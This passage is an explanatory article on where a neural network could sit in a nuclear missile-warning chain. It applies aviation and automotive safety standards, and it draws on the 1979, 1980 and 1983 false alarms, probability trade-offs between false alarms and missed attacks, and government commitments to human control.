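ISO 26262 has no equivalent of EASA's ceiling. Its third edition is still in draft, so the existing table of ASIL decompositions applies, and a neural network can be the QM(D) element alongside a conventional element at D(D).

ISO 21448, which covers dangerous behavior that isn't caused by a malfunction, has no integrity levels for engineers to split. Instead, they look for conditions that could make the car behave dangerously, such as low sun, and then improve the function or restrict its use. They must also show that the remaining risk is acceptable. A second type of sensor can help show this, but only to the extent that it reduces the risk.

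In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. It covers both development errors in AI elements and outputs that are not good enough, and so links the subjects of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Engineers can use redundancy and monitoring as architectural measures under ISO/PAS 8800, but the permitted ASIL splits are still those in ISO 26262.

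## What would such a pairing mean for a nuclear warning chain?

A neural network could work inside one sensor channel of a nuclear warning chain and leave the other channel independent of it. If a network merged the data from both channels instead, one mistake in the network could raise a false alarm or hide a real attack. A second channel justifies a much smaller reduction in assurance level here than in an aircraft, because a false alarm and a missed attack can both be catastrophic, and a pair of sensors can guard well against only one of them. ARP4754A and ISO 26262 were not written for nuclear warning, so every application of their rules in this section is an inference.

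### From sensors to leaders

The American warning chain of 1980 is unusually well documented because a run of false alarms led Congress to investigate it. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), written by two members of the Senate Armed Services Committee, divides the chain into sensors, computers with their communications links, and command posts.

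The sensors were infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars, which track the missile. Computers beside the sensors and at ground stations processed the data and sent them on. The largest computer centre was inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado and belonged to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. NORAD sent its results to three other command posts: the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, the Pentagon's alternate centre in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.

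When the data were ambiguous or suggested a threat, duty officers at the four posts held a "missile display conference" by telephone. If NORAD's commander thought a threat possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A "missile attack conference" would have added the President, but nobody had called one by October 1980.

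At the first stage, officers held 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979 and another 78 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. The satellites compared detections with infrared signatures from earlier Soviet launches, and other events in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar. Only four cases in 1979 and the first half of 1980 reached a threat assessment conference. Two began with real objects (a decaying rocket body in low orbit and a Soviet training launch with an unusual flight path), and the other two came from NORAD's own equipment.

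### Two kinds of sensor

Dual phenomenology means confirming a missile warning with sensors that rely on different physical effects. Hart and Goldwater described it as a "fundamental and critical design feature" of the American system. It is a form of channel independence, close to what ARP4754A calls functional independence, because the two functions share little except the missile they are meant to detect.

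Pairing radar with infrared satellites helps because the two make different mistakes. In 1960 a warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. The moon does not look like a rocket motor to an infrared satellite. Sunlight reflected from clouds can cause a false detection in an infrared sensor, but it gives a radar nothing to track.

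However, the two sensors do not report at the same time. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. The satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning and the northern radars about 15, so waiting for the radars used up 10 to 15 minutes. Submarine-launched missiles could arrive sooner and destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts. An attack could therefore destroy the second channel before it could confirm the warning.

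The satellites and the Pave Paws radar, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent their data directly to all four command posts. The other sensors, including the northern radars that would confirm an intercontinental attack, sent data only to NORAD, which passed on its analysis. SAC could therefore compare raw satellite and radar data for a submarine attack. For an intercontinental attack, it had raw satellite data, but its radar confirmation came through NORAD's computers. An engineer drawing a fault tree would have to put those computers beneath both channels wherever SAC relied on NORAD's results.

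### November 1979: a simulated attack on the live display

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's displays showed a mass Soviet attack, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The displays were showing a test scenario that had entered the live warning system. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The system had automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as designed.

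Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, points out that the warning didn't look like a local glitch because screens at SAC and the Pentagon showed the same attack. But those screens were repeating NORAD's output, so their agreement added no evidence of an attack.

The sensors had stayed separate. According to Brown, the satellites and radars were working normally, and the satellites showed no launches and the radars no missiles. Because critical sensor data also reached SAC and the Pentagon directly, officers there noticed anomalies in less than 60 seconds and conclusively judged the attack false in less than six minutes.

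By then, ten fighters and the President's emergency command aircraft had taken off, the latter without the President. Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces went on alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and no nuclear forces went to a higher alert, but Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown wrote within two weeks of the incident and had access to the records, though he also had reason to reassure the President.

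Nobody fully established how the scenario reached the display. The GAO wrote in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that test data had been fed into the live computers by mistake. The National Security Archive calls the popular version, in which someone loaded the wrong tape, a distortion. Software for testing the computers had been "inexplicably transferred" to the regular display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the failure could not be reproduced. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but was refused for lack of funds.

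Brown told Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had made a recurrence impossible. Less than four months later, test data were mistaken for real data twice in two days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March, a computer at a Pave Paws radar not yet in service matched a simulated target to a real one. On 6 March, a switch at a satellite ground station in Australia was in the wrong position during a test, and the station transmitted test data as real. Officers knew that tests were under way and recognised both errors at once.

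These two errors were smaller than the one in November but entered the chain further upstream. In November, raw sensor data exposed the false attack because the simulation had entered after the sensors. Test data that enter at a satellite ground station would presumably appear in both the direct feed and NORAD's analysis, so the two would agree. Only radar data could then show that the attack was false. A warning chain therefore needs direct lines to protect against faults in shared processing and a different kind of sensor to protect against faults in the first sensor's channel.

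### June 1980: a faulty chip in the message equipment

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, where nobody could see any launches. SAC's duty controller nevertheless sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles. Later, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

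NORAD's investigators traced the error to an integrated circuit in a communications multiplexer, which formatted NORAD's results as messages for the other command posts. To check that the lines were open, NORAD sent these messages continuously, in the format it would use in a real attack but with zeros for the numbers of missiles. The circuit was replacing some of the zeros with twos at random.

The shared fault lay further down the chain than in November. NORAD's own warning displays were correct, but NORAD had no way of seeing what it was sending out. The sensors and their direct lines were unaffected. Officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, for three reasons:

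- The sensors had detected nothing.
- The numbers did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce.
- Different command posts were receiving different numbers.

Only the first of these would have helped in November, when the false attack was a realistic scenario and appeared at several command posts.

On 6 June NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and SAC's crews started their engines again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) calls the information almost identical to that of 3 June. But Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests. The chip remains the official explanation, and Hart and Goldwater list an engineering analysis that supports it, but the evidence is less conclusive than the usual story of a 46-cent part suggests.

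The broken chip was a random hardware failure, which every large system has, but the decisions to use attack messages as line tests and to send them without adequate checks were systematic failures, meaning mistakes in the design. GAO attributed the June alarms to insufficient software checks on outgoing messages. It called the communications segment the "single most critical element" of the computer system because all communications passed through it. That segment had a live computer and a spare, but a spare does not help if nobody notices that the messages are wrong.

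NORAD changed the format of the test messages, added error checks and installed a display of what it was transmitting. Testing moved to a separate building that cost $16 million. SAC's duty officer had been instructed to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, but now, under most conditions, he had to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had been nowhere near starting a nuclear war, because people had correctly evaluated the false data. GAO testified in September 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two judgements are about different things. Starting bomber engines is far from launching missiles, but it was still a response by nuclear forces to a fault in a message.

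### September 1983: sunlight in the Soviet satellites

The Soviet chain also combined satellites with radars. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) describes the radars as a second layer based on different physical principles. The first satellites could not pick out a missile against the Earth's surface, so they watched American missile fields at a grazing angle and looked for a rocket motor against black space.

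A single satellite could watch the missile fields for only about six hours a day, so four were enough for continuous coverage, but the Soviet designers planned for nine. According to Podvig, they mainly wanted several satellites to watch the same area at once, which made it less likely that direct sunlight or reflections from clouds would blind them all.

In September 1983, a year after the system entered combat service, it reported American missile launches that had not happened. Investigators later attributed the error to software that mishandled reflections of the sun. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack would hardly have begun with the five missiles the system showed.

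The fault here was inside one sensor channel. Extra satellites provide different viewing angles, but if the same program interprets all their images, they offer little protection against a mistake in that program. The ground radars were independent of the fault, but they could not detect missiles that had only just left their silos, so for the first part of a missile's flight Petrov had only one kind of sensor and his own judgement.

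The Soviet Union had planned to fill that gap with over-the-horizon radars, which bounce signals off the upper atmosphere and were meant to detect launches almost immediately. They never worked well enough to play a significant part.

| Alarm | What shared the fault | What stayed separate |
|---|---|---|
| NORAD, November 1979 | NORAD's warning display and every post that received its output | Satellites, radars and their direct lines |
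| NORAD, June 1980 | Outgoing messages from NORAD to the other posts | Satellites, radars, their direct lines and NORAD's own display |
| Soviet satellites, September 1983 | Satellite data and the software that interpreted them | Ground radars, which could confirm or contradict only later |

None of these alarms shows two kinds of sensor failing together, but three cases are weak evidence that the sensors are independent, because joint failures could be too rare to appear among them. The alarms are better evidence of where independence is lost, which in the American cases was in the computers and messages downstream of the sensors.

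### False alarm and missed attack

A warning chain can fail by reporting an attack that isn't happening or by missing one that is. Suppose two independent sensors each have a 1% chance of a false alarm when there is no attack and a 5% chance of missing a real one. The chain's chance of each error depends on whether one sensor or both must detect an attack before the chain reports it.

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of a missed attack |
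|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1% | 5% |
| Both sensors must report | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% | 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75% |
| Either sensor is enough | 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99% | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% |
| Two of three such sensors | 0.03% | 0.73% |

If a warning requires both sensors to report an attack, false alarms are a hundred times rarer than with one sensor, but the chance of missing an attack almost doubles. If a report from either sensor is enough, missed attacks are twenty times rarer, but false alarms almost double.

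If each of the 78 possible threats of 1979 had carried the stated chance of a false alarm, accepting a warning from either sensor would have produced about three false alarms every two years, and requiring both would have produced one in about 128 years. A correlation of only 0.25 between the sensors' false alarms would undo much of that gain, because both would be wrong together 0.26% of the time, or about once in five years.

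Even a report from both sensors has to be weighed against how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose that only one in a million such events is a real attack. Both sensors detect it 90.25% of the time, and both raise a false alarm in 0.01% of the other cases. If both report an attack, the chance that it is real is then:

(0.000001 × 0.9025) / (0.000001 × 0.9025 + 0.999999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.9%

If one in a thousand such events is real, perhaps because the two countries are in a crisis, the same two reports from unchanged sensors imply a 90% chance of a real attack. This supports an argument by Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whom the National Security Archive cites, that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have had worse outcomes at a time of serious tension.

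The driverless freight train can brake whenever any channel reports an obstacle, because a needless stop only causes a delay. A warning chain has no similarly safe response. If leaders act on a false warning, they may start a nuclear war, and if they wait during a real attack, they may be killed or lose the means to respond. Asking for more data is sometimes the best answer, but it takes minutes they may not have.

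The chain can still apply different rules to different actions. Before June 1980, SAC alerted its bombers on a single indication, because crews can switch the engines off. Reporting an attack to the President required much more evidence. Hart and Goldwater defended the early alert as a prudent step to protect the bombers. But another country may not see such an alert as harmless. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Journalists later asked Pentagon officials whether each side's alert could set off the other's, and one official would not rule it out.

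### Why the standards would give little credit

Under ARP4754A, two independent channels can jointly meet an assurance level only if an accident requires errors in both. Suppose engineers rate a false alarm and a missed attack as equally catastrophic, and the chain reports an attack only if the satellites and the radars both do. A false alarm then requires two errors, so {satellites, radars} is one functional failure set. A missed attack requires only one error, so {satellites} and {radars} are separate single-member sets, and each channel needs level A.

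Accepting a warning from either sensor reverses the sets but doesn't change the result, because each channel could then cause a false alarm by itself. Similarly, each of the two steer-by-wire channels could cause self-steering by itself.

With three independent channels and a two-out-of-three vote, each accident requires two errors. If two channels were at level A and one at level C, every pair would satisfy the catastrophic row of ARP4754A's table. A neural network could in principle be the level C channel, but it would need its own kind of sensor. If the network and a conventional program both read the satellite data, one satellite fault could corrupt two of the three votes. The Soviet experience with over-the-horizon radar suggests that a third kind of sensor that works is hard to find.

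This analysis treats the chain's report as decisive, although officers can reject it. Engineers might account for that power when they assign the severity class, as they do for an aircraft's crew. That would be reasonable only if the officers could discover the error, for example from the other sensor's raw data.

Both channels also have to stay in service. In 2001 a fire at the control station for Russia's warning satellites cut off contact with all four working satellites, and they drifted out of position. The radars still covered most approaches, but for several months no other type of sensor could confirm their reports. Podvig doubts that such losses greatly raised the risk of a mistaken launch, because Soviet and Russian planners had never relied heavily on the system. In a country that did rely on confirmation by two sensors, such a loss would have forced commanders to choose between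 believing one sensor and having no usable warning.

### Three places for a neural network

The effect of a neural network depends on which data it receives and what happens to its output.

| Position of the network | Do the two sensor channels stay separate? | What one network error can do |
|---|---|---|
| Inside one sensor channel | Yes, if it uses nothing from the other channel | Make that channel wrong |
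| As a check on one conventional channel | Yes, if it checks only that channel | Block a true report or pass a false one |
| As a fusion stage fed by both sensors | No | Create or hide an attack for everyone who relies on the result |

#### Inside one sensor channel

A neural network could classify infrared signatures from the satellites. The 1980 system did this by comparing them with those of earlier launches. The radars would keep their conventional software, and each channel would have its own line to the command posts. A mistake like the one in 1983 would then be confined to the satellite channel, and the radar data could contradict it.

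Channels with separate wiring can still share errors. No country has recorded a mass nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train the network partly on simulations. If engineers tuned the radar software on the same simulations, both channels would contain the same assumptions about how an attack begins. This is the problem of shared training data again, but here nobody can collect real examples to correct those assumptions.

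Operators would also have better evidence about false alarms than about missed attacks. They see many harmless events each year and can count how often the network mistakes one for an attack, but they can estimate how often it would miss a real attack only from test launches and simulations. A developer who lowered the measured false alarm rate might be making the network less sensitive to real attacks, and the tests would reveal this only if the simulations were realistic.

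This position keeps the benefit of dual phenomenology but does not justify a lower assurance level for the neural network. With two sensors, each channel can cause one of the two accidents by itself, so the network needs level A. EASA does not accept neural networks above level C, even in aircraft.

#### As a check on a conventional channel

A network could also check a conventional channel's reports for signs that something is wrong. The harm its errors could do depends on its authority. If it can block a satellite warning, and the chain requires both sensors, one network error can hide an attack. A network that can only prompt officers to look again can still delay or mislead them, but it cannot remove the warning.

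The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 suggest how useful such a check might be. In June 1980 the numbers were random. A network trained on plausible attacks would probably have flagged them, but so would a short conventional program, and NORAD's remedies were a new message format and ordinary error checks. In November 1979 the false attack came from a scenario written to resemble a real one, so a network that judged only whether the pattern was plausible might well have accepted it. Comparing the display with the sensors, which needs no machine learning, exposed the error.

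The reverse arrangement, in which a conventional program checks the network, is more promising. The program could reject any launch report unless the raw data contained a heat source in the right place. But the unequal split used in aviation works best when the conventional channel can fall back on a safe action. Here the program would have to choose between two dangerous answers, so a crude rule that erred on one side would not be enough.

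#### As a fusion stage

Sensor fusion is the most tempting place to put a neural network. A network that received all the satellite and radar data could find weak patterns that don't show up in either source alone, and could give officers one assessment instead of several conflicting displays. With good data, it might raise fewer false alarms and miss fewer attacks than any simple voting rule.

The fusion network would also sit beneath both channels in the fault tree. If the command posts acted on its output, the network alone would form one functional failure set for false alarms and another for missed attacks, even if the sensors were perfectly independent. NORAD's computers occupied the same position in November 1979, when a single error made a false attack appear on screens in several places at once.

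Engineers can read a conventional voter's rule, "report an attack only if both sensors do", and test every combination of inputs. A trained network has no such rule unless somebody adds it afterwards. It may have learned to ignore a silent radar when the satellite signal is strong, because the radar often reported late in the training data. A fault in the satellite sensor alone could then produce a confident warning, and the output would not show that the network had ignored the radar.

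Designers could limit the damage by keeping separate lines that send the command posts raw data from each sensor alongside the fused assessment. A conventional rule could block any fused warning that lacked support from both sensors, but it would bring back the 9.75% chance of a missed attack in the example. Officers would also have to keep looking at the raw data. In 1979, those at SAC and the Pentagon noticed the anomalies within a minute because sensor data reached them without passing through NORAD. If a later design gave officers only the fused assessment, they would have nothing to compare it with.

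### When somebody wants both channels to fail

A warning chain has opponents who can look for hard inputs, whereas everything so far assumes that such inputs turn up by chance. Common mode analysis in aviation does not normally cover an intelligent enemy attacking both channels at once.

Deception makes joint failures more likely, because an opponent who can choose the input will pick one on which both channels are likely to fail. In the earlier example with easy and hard inputs, an opponent who always presented a hard input would make joint failures a hundred times more frequent without altering either program.

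Sensors that rely on different physical effects are harder to deceive. To fake an attack, an opponent would have to produce heat that resembles a rocket motor and then, minutes later, radar echoes on a matching path. To hide a real attack, the opponent would have to defeat both sensors. Tampering with the shared computers or messages may be easier. The American alarms were accidental, but they show how convincing false data can be when it enters at that stage.

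Hart and Goldwater raised a related danger when they asked whether the controllers, who had handled the false data of June 1980 well, could have dealt with a real attack "preceded by stray and erroneous data introduced into the system". An opponent could use a series of false alarms to teach officers to distrust the displays, or to keep them searching for a fault while missiles were in the air. Both tactics target the human judgement that is supposed to protect against errors in the rest of the warning chain.

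Neural networks give an opponent further options. Researchers have shown many times that small, deliberate changes to an input can make a network misclassify it, and that changes designed for one network often fool others. Two networks, one for each sensor, might therefore share a weakness even if their developers worked independently. An opponent who could alter the training data could also plant an error in advance. A conventional radar channel would probably not be fooled by changes designed for the satellites' network, which is a good reason to pair unlike methods. If a network were used in the fusion position instead, an opponent would have to fool only that one.

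### What governments have said about AI and human control

American officials have long relied on people as the last safeguard. Brown warned Carter in 1980 that a malfunction might someday cause another false alert, but argued that human safeguards would prevent any irretrievable action. The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for use if an attack had cut off the country's leaders. A few officers in a bunker could have sent launch orders to the missiles under conditions such as nuclear detonations and lost contact with commanders.

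More recent statements keep the decision with people but leave room for AI in the stages before it. In the 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the President's decisions on nuclear use. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. The following month, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American defence authorisation act for 2025 made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a presidential decision on nuclear use. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and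 communications.

These commitments mostly concern who decides. They do not specify where in the warning chain a network may be used, what assurance it needs or whether each sensor must keep a separate line to decision-makers. All three positions above could be compatible with a promise that a human makes the final choice. The 2022 wording goes furthest, because "informing" a decision includes warning, but a person who approves a fusion network's output is arguably still in the loop.

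Human control is a weaker safeguard if the human cannot check the warning. Podvig writes that because time is so short, procedures for assessing information and making decisions "have to be almost automatic". An officer with a few minutes and one fused assessment may be able to do little more than accept it. With separate satellite and radar data, the officer can compare the sources before acting, as SAC's duty officers had to do after June 1980.

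Hart and Goldwater also recommended keeping the people who judge whether the country is under attack separate from those who respond. They found no disagreement among the officers and civilians they asked, but noted that hardly anyone had formally studied the matter. The recommendation applies the idea of independence to organisations. If one AI system both assessed the attack and proposed the response, a single error could affect both, even with a different officer in charge of each.
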